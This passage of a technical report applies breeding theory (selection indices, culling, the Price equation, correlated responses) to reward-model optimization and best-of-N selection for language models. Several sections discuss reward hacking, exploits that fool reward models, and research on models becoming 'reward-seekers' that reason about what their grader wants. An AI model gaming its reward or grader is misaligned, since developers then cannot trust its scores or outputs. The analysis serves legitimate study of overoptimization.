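- the variance of the score is 1 − k
- the variance of the true objective is ρ²(1 − k) + 1 − ρ², or 1 − kρ²
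- the covariance between them is ρ(1 − k)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the new correlation:

ρ′ = ρ√(1 − k) / √(1 − kρ²)

If a developer keeps the top 10 per cent of outputs, x is 1.28, i is 1.75 and k is 0.83. A proxy-target correlation of 0.6 then falls to 0.29 among the outputs kept. It would fall to 0.41 if the developer kept the top half, and to 0.23 with the top 1 per cent.

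The slope of quality on the score is their covariance divided by the variance of the score, so after selection it is ρ(1 − k)/(1 − k) = ρ, the same as before. An output that scores one unit higher than another is better by 0.6 units on average, whether or not both have survived a cut. The correlation falls because the survivors' scores vary less, while the part of their quality that the score doesn't predict varies as much as before.

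This matters when a developer checks a reward model using only outputs that have already passed it. A correlation of 0.29 in that sample would make a reasonably good proxy look poor. The slope is a fairer measure if the relation is linear. A lower slope among high-scoring outputs would suggest the bend described earlier.

Among the survivors, true quality and error also become negatively correlated. If the score is true quality plus independent error, a mediocre answer needs a large lucky error to reach the top tenth, but an excellent answer can get there without one. With ρ = 0.6 and the top tenth kept, the correlation between true quality and error falls from zero to −0.70.

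Breeders call this the Bulmer effect. *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling in plant breeding* (Batista, Gaynor and colleagues, 2021) describes it for a sum of two traits, where selecting on the sum makes the traits negatively correlated. In a proxy score, the two parts are the true value and the error. The original score can't separate them because it measures only their sum, but a second score with different errors can.

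### Averaging two scores

Take two scores that each correlate at ρ with the true objective and at r with each other. Their average correlates with the true objective at

ρ × √(2 / (1 + r))

If ρ is 0.6 and the errors are independent, the two scores correlate only because both correlate with the truth, so r is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Their average then has a correlation of 0.73 with the truth. If the scores share errors and r is 0.8, that correlation is only 0.63.

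Selecting the best of 100 outputs by one score gives an expected gain of 1.50 standard deviations in the true objective. Averaging two scores raises the expected gain to 1.82 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.59 if the scores correlate at 0.8.

Weighting two scores equally can be worse than using the better score alone. For example, if a developer averages a score with a correlation of 0.6 and another with a correlation of 0.3, again with independent errors, the average has a correlation of 0.59.

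### The selection index

Breeders have had a method for choosing the weights since the 1930s, when Smith devised one for plants. Hazel's version for livestock followed in 1943. A *selection index* is a weighted sum of measurements, and the best weights are

b = P⁻¹Ga

P holds the variances and covariances of the measurements. G holds the covariances between the measurements and the heritable parts of the traits the breeder cares about, and a gives the value of one unit of each trait. A developer with a single true objective can replace Ga with a list of each score's covariance with that objective. Multiplying by the inverse of P then corrects for overlap, so information shared by two scores isn't counted twice.

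For two scores in standard deviations, with correlations ρ₁ and ρ₂ to the true objective, the weights are

b₁ = (ρ₁ − rρ₂) / (1 − r²)

b₂ = (ρ₂ − rρ₁) / (1 − r²)

If the scores and the true objective are jointly normal, this index equals the expected true quality of an output given all its scores. Choosing the output with the highest index is then the best use of those scores.

In the example with correlations of 0.6 and 0.3, the weights are 0.56 and 0.20, and the index has a correlation of 0.63. Two scores that each have a correlation of 0.6, and correlate with each other at 0.8, give an index with the same correlation. A weak second score with independent errors can therefore add as much as a strong one that mostly repeats the first.

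A second measurement can help even if it doesn't correlate with quality. Suppose a reward model has a correlation of 0.6 with quality but is biased towards long answers, so its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with length. Suppose also that length has no correlation with quality. The formula gives the reward model a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of −0.4, and the combined score has a correlation of 0.69 with quality. Length correlates with the reward model's error, so subtracting it removes part of that error.

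A developer has to estimate these weights from labelled outputs, again using the correlations within prompts. With few labels, the estimates may be far from the best weights.

### Minimum standards for each score

Many filtering systems set a threshold for each score and reject any output that fails one. Breeders call this *independent culling levels* and have long compared it with the index, which adds the scores together. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) compares both with a third method, *tandem selection*, which improves one trait at a time over several generations.

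In theory, the index is the most effective of the three. Batista and colleagues explain that it beats strict culling because culling rejects a candidate that falls just short on one trait, even if it is exceptional on all the others.

The difference can be small if the thresholds are good. The expected gain from two thresholds applied together, as given in *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection for the simultaneous improvement*, is

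(ρ₁Z₁I₂ + ρ₂Z₂I₁) / α

in standard deviations of the true objective. α is the share of candidates that pass both thresholds. Z₁ is the height of the normal curve at the first threshold, and I₂ is the probability that a candidate exactly at the first threshold passes the second. Z₂ and I₁ are the same with the thresholds swapped.

When two scores each have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality and their errors are independent, keeping the top 1 per cent of outputs by one score gives a gain of 1.60 standard deviations. Applying equal thresholds to both scores, set so that 1 per cent of outputs pass both, gives 1.86. Keeping the top 1 per cent by an index that combines the scores gives 1.94, so using the second score as a separate filter provides most of the gain that the index would.

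Culling falls much further behind the index when its thresholds are badly chosen. Batista and colleagues simulated 20 cycles of crop breeding with two traits that had a genetic correlation of −0.5. When they recalculated the best thresholds every cycle, culling gained about as much as the index. Even with almost perfectly accurate selection, the index was only 4 per cent ahead. When they instead kept the top 10 per cent on each trait regardless of its importance, the index achieved 10 per cent more gain per unit of genetic diversity lost if the traits were equally important, 128 per cent more if one was 2.5 times as important, and 310 per cent more if it was five times as important. In that last case, the best threshold on the less important trait kept 99 per cent of the plants.

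These figures describe many generations, so they don't apply directly to one batch of outputs. But the error is easy to make in either setting. A developer who applies equally strict cuts for correctness and formatting will throw away many correct answers because of minor formatting faults.

Thresholds can still be safer than an index if the scores are not normal. Suppose an exploit scores six standard deviations above average on one reward model and one below average on another. The mean of its two scores is 2.5. Among 100 ordinary answers, the highest mean is typically about 2.1 if the two models' errors are independent, so an index that averages the scores would select the exploit. A rule that rejects anything below average on either score would remove it. A weighted sum lets an extreme value on one score make up for failure on another, which is a weakness when extreme values are mostly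 errors.

### When a cheap first filter pays

An index needs every score for every candidate, and this can be too expensive. Batista and colleagues give the example of bread quality in wheat, which breeders can't afford to measure on thousands of plants. To measure every trait on every plant, breeders would have to start with fewer plants, which would reduce selection intensity.

The statistician William Cochran worked out a compromise, which Young and others developed further. Breeders first measure the traits that are cheap to measure, discard the worst candidates, and measure the more expensive traits only on the rest. At each stage they select on the best index of everything measured so far, so the early measurements still affect the final selection.

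The table compares four ways of selecting from 100 outputs with two scores of 0.6 whose errors are independent.

| Procedure | Outputs needing the second score | Gain in true objective |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 on the first score | 0 | 1.50 |
| Top ten on the first score, then the best of them on the second | 10 | 1.73 |
| Top ten on the first score, then the best average of both | 10 | 1.80 |
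| Best average among all 100 | 100 | 1.82 |

The third procedure achieves about 99 per cent of the full gain with a tenth as many second scorings. Using real breeding data, *Combined Multistage Linear Genomic Selection Indices To Predict the Net Genetic Merit* estimated that a two-stage index achieved 97.3 to 97.7 per cent of the response to measuring everything at once.

The second procedure is worse than the third because it ignores the first score after the cut, as filtering systems often do. The survivors' first scores vary less than before, but the slope has not changed, so each point of difference still counts as much as it did.

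Even a poor first filter can help when the second score is expensive. Suppose a developer can afford only ten careful evaluations, whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality. Taking the best of ten random outputs gives a gain of 0.92. If a cheap score with a correlation of only 0.3 first picks the ten from a batch of 100, the gain rises to about 1.4. But the developer has to generate 90 more outputs, so the filter saves money only if generating and scoring them costs less than the extra careful evaluations needed for the same gain.

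The exact theory becomes difficult with many stages because the scores are no longer normally distributed after the first cut. Cerón-Rojas and Crossa report that nobody has found a way to calculate the optimal index's selection intensities for an arbitrary number of stages. Xu and Muir's alternative makes each stage's index uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which simplifies the calculation but gives a smaller response after the first stage. A developer can avoid the problem by simulating the whole procedure on a stored batch of labelled outputs.

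### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble applies the same idea to reward models by scoring each output with several of them. An early test was that of Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, who adapted the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and, in their main best-of-N experiment, five proxies with 44 million each. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. They combined the five scores in three ways:

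- the mean
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus half the variance between the five

The second and third are *pessimistic*, because they mark an output down when the models disagree about it.

With N up to 12,500, neither pessimistic method showed overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. At the largest N, all three methods did better than the average single model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The advantage may be smaller at lower N, because a single model that has passed its peak does worst at the largest N.

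Taking the lowest score amounts to independent culling. The lowest of five scores exceeds a threshold only if all five do, so choosing the output with the highest minimum is like raising a common threshold until one output is left. Using the minimum prevents one model's very large overestimate from outweighing the other four scores, as it can in a mean or any other weighted sum. This fits the result with noisy labels.

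### Do ensembles share their errors?

The main objection to ensembles, as raised earlier, is that their members share errors. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on identical data, including the same reversed labels. The models differed only in the starting values of their final scoring layer and in the order of the training examples.

The formula for averages shows how much this could matter. For m scores that each correlate at ρ with the truth and at r with each other, the average has a correlation of

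ρ × √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

As m grows, this approaches ρ/√r. With ρ = 0.6 and independent errors, five models reach 0.86 and the limit is 1. With r = 0.8, five models reach 0.65 and the limit is 0.67, so even a thousand such models would be worse than two with independent errors.

Penalizing disagreement has the same limitation. When r is 0.8, error makes up 0.64 of each score's variance, of which 0.44 is shared by all the models and 0.20 is specific to each one. Only the specific part produces disagreement, so any method that looks for disagreement misses more than two thirds of the error variance.

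But overoptimization depends on errors among the very highest scores, and filters may share these errors less than ordinary ones. In the earlier example with one exploit in 1,000 outputs, the true objective peaked just below N = 40. Suppose an ensemble catches nine exploits in ten because only some of its members score them highly. The remaining exploits occur once in 10,000 outputs, and the true objective still peaks, but now just below N = 300.

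This would reconcile the two main findings. Coste and colleagues saw no decline with pessimistic scoring, so the errors that caused overoptimization must have varied enough between training runs for the ensemble to catch them. Eisenstein and others found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors but don't eliminate it. Coste and colleagues' gold standard was also a reward model, so any error it shared with the proxies would have counted as quality.

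The objection is therefore a reason to choose ensemble members that differ in more than their random seed. A program that runs the code, or a reward model trained on other people's judgements, may add more than several more copies of the best reward model would, even if that filter is less accurate.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues tested a form of pessimism that needs only one reward model. They trained a small second network on typical answers from the language model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. Its predictions tend to be good for answers like those in training and bad for unusual ones. Their method, which they call "caution", subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward, so an unfamiliar answer needs a higher reward to be selected. This makes unfamiliarity a second measurement in the index, with a negative weight,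 like length in the earlier example.

They tested N up to 512 on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
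| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points over the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy improved steadily with N, but in their own figures it falls 1.5 points from its peak. They also report a 15.5 per cent improvement over the reward model's final accuracy. This appears to compare the combination's best accuracy with the reward model's worst, since 82.6 is 15.5 per cent more than 71.5. At N = 512 for both, the improvement is 13 per cent.

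The GSM8K results fit the theory of selection indices, in which two measurements that each carry some information work better together than either does alone. In another test on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty's share of the total weight. Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2 per cent with no penalty to 81.0 per cent when the penalty's share was 0.8, then fell to 79.8 per cent with the penalty alone.

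On the other two tasks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward model halved accuracy at N = 512. An index with the right weights can't do worse than one of its parts alone, so the weights must have been wrong for this task. The reward model gave its highest scores almost entirely to wrong answers, so its best weight may have been zero or negative. Weights chosen on one task may not suit another.

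Accuracy also depends on what the second network predicts. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own representation, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent. Larger versions of the second network had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones but led to slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they could also predict unfamiliar answers well and so stopped flagging them.

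In one of their examples, a problem about laundry, the model halved the wrong person's total and reached a wrong answer after a long explanation. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000, but with the penalty it ranked 996th. The answer also left out the required format for the final number, which may be why it looked unfamiliar. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring answers in the usual format rather than from detecting bad reasoning. The penalty would also count against a correct answer reached by an unusual route.

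## What changes when selected outputs shape the next round?

Filtering a fixed batch stops once a single output is left. Developers can go further by training the model on the winners, or by having it rewrite the best prompt or program into new versions. The next batch then starts from a new average and has fresh variation to select from, so repeated rounds can raise the proxy score far beyond what one batch allows. They can also lower true quality in ways that best-of-N cannot, because the winners' advantage may not carry over and the rewriting may do damage of its own. (Derivations and numbers in this section without a named source are this report's own.)

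### The change from one round to the next

From one round to the next, the average candidate's true objective changes by

ΔT = t × b × S + δ

S is the selection differential on the proxy. The slope b is the average difference in true quality between candidates whose proxy scores differ by one unit, so bS is the winners' lead in true quality over the average candidate. Transmission, t, is the share of that lead that the next round's candidates keep. The drift, δ, is the average change in true quality that training or rewriting would cause if the developer had picked the winners at random.

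Suppose a program writes 16 versions of an instruction, and their scores on a small test have a standard deviation of 6 points. The winner scores 1.77 × 6 = 10.6 points above the average version. If b is 0.3, its true lead is 3.2 points. If rewriting preserves half of that lead but lowers the true score by 1 point on average, the next round's versions are 0.6 points better than this round's. With a noisier test and a b of 0.15, they would be 0.2 points worse.

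In the one-shot baseline, a decline like this cannot happen as long as the proxy-target correlation is positive. In repeated rounds it can, because a negative drift can outweigh a weak positive response to selection. A developer who looks only at the winners' scores may not notice the decline, because every round's winner still scores about 10 points above its average rival.

Keeping the current version unless a rewrite scores higher is a poor safeguard when scores are noisy. Hu and Tang consider a rewrite that is truly worse by e, tested with noise whose standard deviation is also e. The rewrite scores higher than the current version about 16 per cent of the time. When it does, the noise has inflated its score by 1.53e on average, so the system records an average gain of about 0.53e while the true objective falls by e.

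### Selection and transmission in the Price equation

The recursion follows from the Price equation, introduced earlier as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Let z be true quality and w each candidate's relative contribution to the next round. The first term, selection, is the winners' average lead in true quality, bS. For the second term, suppose a candidate whose true quality exceeds the average by x produces new candidates that exceed that same average by tx + δ. The change from the candidate to the new ones, Δz, is then δ − (1 − t)x, which averages δ − (1 − t)bS over the winners. Adding the two terms gives tbS + δ.

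Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning but divide the change differently. Their population is all possible pairs of a prompt and an output, and w is the factor by which a training step changes a pair's probability. The transmission term is zero for any trait of the text itself, because an answer that flatters the user still does so after the model has changed. If training barely raises the winners' probabilities, w stays close to one and the selection term is small. The recursion would describe the same event as strong selection with poor transmission. That description is more useful for planning, because a developer knows S before training starts.

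The transmission term matters again for traits inside the model, because training may change how strongly the same text activates a feature or how the model represents that feature.

The 2026 paper *PRICE-RL* splits each update of a reinforcement-learning algorithm for designing biological sequences into two parts, which it calls selection and transmission. Selection changes the probabilities of sequences the model already produces. Transmission moves the model towards new sequences, which is closer to what breeders would call new variation. The algorithm steers selection's share of the update towards a target that depends on how quickly rewards change between similar sequences. On a set of 149,361 protein variants, it matched the search method AdaLead after 500 evaluations and beat it by 12.4 per cent after 8,000.

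The same share serves as a warning of reward hacking. With a deliberately weak proxy, the warning came before an alarm based on the proxy's variance in all 16 runs, by an average of 18.6 rounds. For models that write text token by token, the two parts of the split still add up to the whole update. But that is true of any correct split, so it isn't evidence that the warning would work for a chatbot.

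### What new variation adds

Suppose a developer keeps the top 10 per cent of candidates in each of three rounds. The table gives the survivors' average proxy score, in standard deviations of the first batch, if their full advantage carries over to the next round.

| Between rounds | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.75 | 2.67 | 3.37 |
| Half the original variance added back | 1.75 | 3.10 | 4.40 |
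| Variance fully renewed | 1.75 | 3.51 | 5.26 |

If no new variation arises between rounds, keeping the top 10 per cent three times is the same as keeping the top 0.1 per cent once. If variation is fully renewed, each cut adds as much as the first, for a total gain of 5.26 standard deviations. A single best-of-N would need about eight million draws per prompt to match that. With full transmission and renewal, three rounds of best-of-10 gain 4.62 standard deviations from only 30 draws, while a single batch would need nearly 300,000.

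Scores this high are far outside the range in which the proxy was tested. After three rounds of full renewal, the average candidate's score reaches 5.26, a level that only about one in 14 million of the original model's outputs would exceed. If a developer trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of those original outputs, there would be about a 1 in 70 chance that any of the 200,000 outputs scored above 5.26.

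A mild bend that hardly matters for one-shot selection can make a third round harmful. In the earlier example of answers that improve with detail and then become bloated, best-of-N stayed better than an average output until N reached tens of thousands. But with full renewal and a 10 per cent cut, the next round's candidates average 0.59 standard deviations of true quality after one round, 0.26 after two and −1.00 after three.

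### Where the variation comes from

Sexual reproduction renews variation through *segregation*. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so even full siblings differ. If very many genes each have a small effect, segregation adds back half of the original genetic variance every generation, however similar the selected parents are. The middle row of the table shows the result for a perfectly heritable trait selected equally in both sexes. Mutation adds new variants, but much more slowly.

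A language model gets new variation from random sampling and from rewriting. Training on winners doesn't create any by itself. If a model learned to reproduce the distribution of its best-of-10 outputs exactly, the best of 10 draws from the new model would be distributed like the best of 100 from the old one. Three rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,000, with a selection intensity of 3.24 rather than 4.62, which is three times the intensity of one round. But a model can keep generating outputs, unlike a fixed batch, so seven such rounds would be equivalent to best-of-10,000,000 while using 10 draws per prompt in each round.

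Rewriting is more like mutation, except that mutations are random and a language model tries to make improvements. Rewriting may also be a poor substitute for recombination. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* reports a median error of 0.200 when a model was given several of its best equations and told to combine their best parts, compared with 0.049 when it proposed equations from scratch.

A process that keeps few winners depends heavily on new variation. If each round builds on M winners and adds nothing new, chance alone removes about 1/M of the remaining variance per round. When most of the variance in scores is noise, the response is proportional to the remaining real variance, so it shrinks by the same fraction each round, and the total response can't exceed M times the first round's. With M = 1, no variation is left after the first round, so a prompt optimizer that keeps only its best prompt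 gets all its later progress from rewriting.

Reinforcement learning can measurably reduce variation. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. They then measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 128 attempts succeeded.

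| Benchmark | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 128 attempts, before | 128 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 21.1% | 25.7% | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.1% | 26.8% | 51.0% | 49.3% |

The success rate with 128 attempts is what best-of-128 would achieve with a perfect scorer. On CodeContests, selection could add 33.0 percentage points before training and 25.9 afterwards, so the possible gain fell by about a fifth. Some of that drop is unavoidable when single attempts get better, but the success rate with 128 attempts also fell, so the model lost solutions it used to find. Its outputs also became less random. Bagirov and colleagues suggest training the model on the best reward among several attempts instead of the average, which improved best-of-k results by up to 3.7 points over the alternatives they tested.

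These figures compare a model before and after a whole training run that used a fairly accurate reward. They don't show how quickly variation disappears from round to round, or how much would remain after fine-tuning on best-of-N winners.

### How a positive correlation can turn negative

The slope b can also change between rounds, and even reverse sign. Breeders have a standard explanation for why this happens when they select for two traits at once. Gene variants that improve both traits soon become universal, and variants that harm both disappear. Most of the remaining variants improve one trait and harm the other, so the genetic correlation between the two traits becomes negative.

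Selecting on the proxy alone can have the same result. Suppose a genome has six places, or *loci*, each with two equally common variants. Effects add up, and variants at different loci combine freely. At three loci, one variant adds 2 points to the proxy and 1 to the true objective. At the other three, one variant adds 1 point to the proxy but takes 1 off the true objective. If each extra proxy point doubles a candidate's expected number of offspring, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers quadruples each round for the variants that raise both scores and doubles for those that raise only the proxy.

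| Round | Frequency of variants good for both | Frequency of trade-off variants | Mean proxy | Mean true objective | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4.50 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 80% | 67% | 6.80 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 94% | 80% | 8.05 | 0.42 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 8.57 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 99.6% | 94% | 8.80 | 0.16 | −0.73 |

The true objective rises while the good variants spread. By the second round nearly every candidate has them, so the remaining differences in proxy score come mainly from the trade-off variants, and further selection lowers the true objective. Eventually every candidate has all six proxy-raising variants, which puts the proxy at its maximum of 9 and the true objective back at zero.

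The outcome depends on the good variants having the larger effect on the proxy. If all six variants added the same amount to the proxy, they would spread at the same rate and the correlation would never change. If the trade-off variants had the larger effect, they would become universal first and the correlation would rise. If the proxy mostly tracks true quality, we can reasonably expect the good variants to spread first, but an exploit with a very large effect on the proxy would spread before them.

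A negative correlation isn't always a sign of trouble. If the breeder in this example selected on the sum of the proxy and the true objective, each good variant would add 3 points to that sum and each trade-off variant would add nothing. The trade-off variants would stay at 50 per cent, and the true objective would rise to 1.5 and stay there, while the correlation approached −1. If the breeder then stopped measuring the true objective and selected on the proxy alone, the true objective would fall back to zero.

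New variation can keep the correlation from changing sign. *Optimal evolutionary control for artificial selection on molecular phenotypes* (2019), a theoretical paper, treats the variances and covariances of traits as roughly constant, because even under moderately strong selection they depend mainly on the supply of mutations. In a system that rewrites prompts, the long-run correlation would similarly depend on whether new rewrites that raise the score usually also improve the prompt.

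The example's arithmetic applies to any features that outputs combine freely and whose effects add up. Once every answer is in the right format and addresses the question, differences in score must come from other features. Those may be mostly harmful, such as flattery or padding, but that is conjecture. But text features don't form a fixed list of variants, their effects interact, and training on one can change others.

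There is some direct evidence of reversals in models, but not all of them happen for the breeders' reason. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge model's traits, such as a preference between elephants and tigers, pass to a model trained on its scores. In one experiment, the reward moved the trained model towards smaller numbers, from an average of 9.5 to between 3 and 6, where the relation between score and trait was negative. This move to a region with a different relation resembles the bent curve more than the six loci. In experiments with syllables, that explanation predicted the wrong direction, and the reversal instead matched a change in which outputs the model drew for the same prompts, which is closer to the breeders' account.

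The reversal with numbers was also fragile, appearing with the wording used in training but not with other wordings.

### Selection limits

Breeders say that a trait has reached a *selection limit* when it stops responding to continued selection. The simplest cause is that no useful variation is left. In the six-locus example, the variance of the proxy falls from 3.75 to 0.21 in four rounds. A trait can also stop responding while variation remains, because extreme animals may be less fertile, or the best animals may owe their quality to combinations of genes that they can't pass on intact.

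GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, has a limit of the first kind. It scores several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so if all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Drift can cause the second kind. In the example of the rewritten instruction with b = 0.3, progress stops when the selection differential falls from 10.6 points to 6.7, because the part of the winners' lead that carries over then only makes up for the point lost in rewriting. The versions would still differ, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

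Crossing two lines of animals that have stopped responding to selection can restart progress if they lost different variants, as it did with mice selected for building large nests. A developer could try something similar by bringing back outputs from an earlier model, but this is only worthwhile if selecting on the proxy still raises the true objective. In the six-locus example after round 4, bringing back the variants that the trade-off variants had displaced would raise the true objective at first, but continued selection on the proxy would lower it again.

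### Traits that spread without anyone selecting them

In a Soviet experiment that began in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues compare this with what they call *trait hitchhiking*, in which reinforcement learning makes a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. The change in a trait of the text over one training step is the covariance between that trait and w. This is the breeders' correlated response, and it can occur in a trait that nobody is measuring.

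They tested this on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. It didn't do so when the suggestions were absent in training, or when they were right 10 per cent or 25 per cent of the time, the second of which is no better than guessing among four options.

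Following a good suggestion directly earns reward, so deference to suggestions isn't quite like the foxes' ears. It is a shortcut that worked in training and failed in the test. In a second experiment, the researchers tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 training steps, although accuracy kept improving after that.

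In the arithmetic experiment, the covariances came within 0.033 of the final change, and for the internal features the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.98. This close match is expected, because w compares the model before a step with the model after it, so the equation has to hold apart from sampling error. The arithmetic experiment does show that about 2,000 outputs per training step can be enough to estimate the terms. Neither experiment shows that anyone could have predicted the changes before training, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting, not forecasting. Forecasting also requires a rule for how the covariance itself will change. Breeders get theirs by assuming that heritabilities and genetic correlations stay roughly constant, an assumption that fails in the six-locus example.

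If developers know which trait they are worried about, they can subtract a penalty for it from the reward. This is a selection index with a negative weight on that trait, like the length correction described earlier.

Correlated responses can be large even when the reward is sensitive to the behaviour that suffers. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) trained a model for Indian languages on the scores of a judge model. The trained model's accuracy at following instructions about a supplied text rose by about five points, while its score for extracting answers from such a text fell by two thirds. This was one run in one language, so it shows only that such a trade-off is possible. The paper also found that when answers to the same prompt used different scripts, those in the Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average. Selecting on that reward would tend to spread the Latin script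 even if nobody intended it.

The trait that most worries safety researchers is *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what its grader will reward instead of just doing the task. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking would spread. This depends on whether reward-seeking attempts score better at first, how quickly each approach improves with practice, and how much practice in one training environment helps in others. A trick that works in only one environment gets reinforced only there, but reward-seeking can earn reward in all of them. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the tricks do, it will become dominant given enough different environments, even if it starts out very rare.

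In the model, every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and getting better at ordinary problem-solving doesn't make reward-seeking attempts more successful. The post calls such assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them in small models where researchers can measure each quantity. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) makes some progress toward such tests with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement-learning setups.

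Evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that later versions of a model from one training run sided more with the preferences they attributed to their grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The toy model can fit both results, since reward-seeking might have started out rarer in Olmo 3 or provided less of an advantage there. To predict which models will become reward-seekers, researchers would have to measure how common reward-seeking is before training and how much advantage it would provide.

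## What happened when breeders selected on a proxy for many generations?

The traits that breeders selected on mostly kept improving for decades, while several traits that nobody measured got worse. Breeding theory usually predicts the direction of these side effects correctly, but it is less reliable about their size. Newer experiments use a statistical model as the proxy, much as developers use a reward model, and show how quickly such a model can go out of date. (Calculations in this section without a named source, and the comparisons with reward models, are this report's own.)

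### Predicted and observed side effects

To predict how several traits will change at once, breeders use a matrix form of the breeder's equation:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's mean over one generation, and β lists how strongly selection acts on each trait. The diagonal entries of the matrix G are the traits' genetic variances, which determine how each trait responds to selection on itself. The other entries are genetic covariances, which determine each trait's correlated response to selection on the others.

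Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, tested the equation on 16 traits of *Brassica rapa*, a relative of cabbage: plant height, three measures of flower size and 12 scent compounds. In the first experiment, breeders selected only for tall or short plants for three generations. Every other trait had a positive genetic correlation with height, so the equation predicted increases in the tall line and decreases in the short line. Height changed in the right direction, but less than predicted. Most scents also moved in the right direction, although about half of those predictions were too uncertain to rule out no change. The predictions for flower size were wrong, as flowers got bigger in the short line and hardly changed in the tall one.

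In the second experiment, insects did the selecting for nine generations. With bumblebees, nine of the 12 scents changed in the predicted direction and within the predicted range. The bees selected directly against three of these nine, but positive genetic correlations with other traits outweighed that selection. With hoverflies, only one scent clearly matched its prediction, and flower size again changed in the opposite direction from its prediction.

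One reason for such errors is that G changes. In the tall line, the genetic variance of height fell from about 23 to 2.8 square centimetres in three generations, while in the short line it hardly changed. Bohren, Hill and Robertson had studied this problem in 1966 in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*. Genetic covariances depend on gene frequencies, so upward and downward selection soon produce different covariances and therefore responses of different sizes.

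In one chicken experiment, selection lowered antibody levels more than it raised them, largely because of a single gene. In *Divergent selection for natural antibodies in poultry*, breeders selected one line for high total antibody levels and another for low levels. After seven generations, one class of antibody had fallen by 2.71 genetic standard deviations in the low line but risen by only 1.92 in the high line. The gene *TLR1A* accounted for 0.65 of the 1.60 units lost in the low line and 0.21 of the 1.13 units gained in the high line. Without its contribution, the responses were almost equal, at 0.95 and 0.92 units.

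### More milk, fewer pregnancies

Between 1964 and 2004, the annual milk yield of US Holstein cows rose by 79 per cent, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, and the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Since 1964, the University of Minnesota has kept an unselected line of Holsteins under the same conditions as a line selected for milk, which helps separate the effects of selection from those of changes in feeding or housing. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the selected line followed both national trends, while milk yield and time to conceive did not change in the unselected line. Nobody was selecting for lower fertility, so the decline must have been a correlated response to selection for milk.

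Milk yield rose in an almost straight line over the 40 years. Selection changed the frequency of about 40 per cent of the genetic markers by at least ten percentage points, but Ma and colleagues found no marker that selection had driven to a frequency of 100 per cent, so plenty of variation remained. The markers' estimated effects on milk and fertility were more negatively correlated in selected regions containing known fertility genes than across the genome as a whole.

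A single genetic variant can both raise yield and do serious harm. In *A 660-Kb Deletion with Antagonistic Effects on Fertility and Milk Production*, Kadri, Sahana and colleagues (2014) found that some Nordic Red cattle lack a stretch of about 660,000 DNA letters on chromosome 12. Animals with one copy of the deletion produce more milk, but embryos with two copies die. None of the 4,407 Finnish and Swedish animals examined had two copies. Inseminations that paired a carrier bull with the daughter of another carrier bull were about five percentage points more likely to have failed by day 150.

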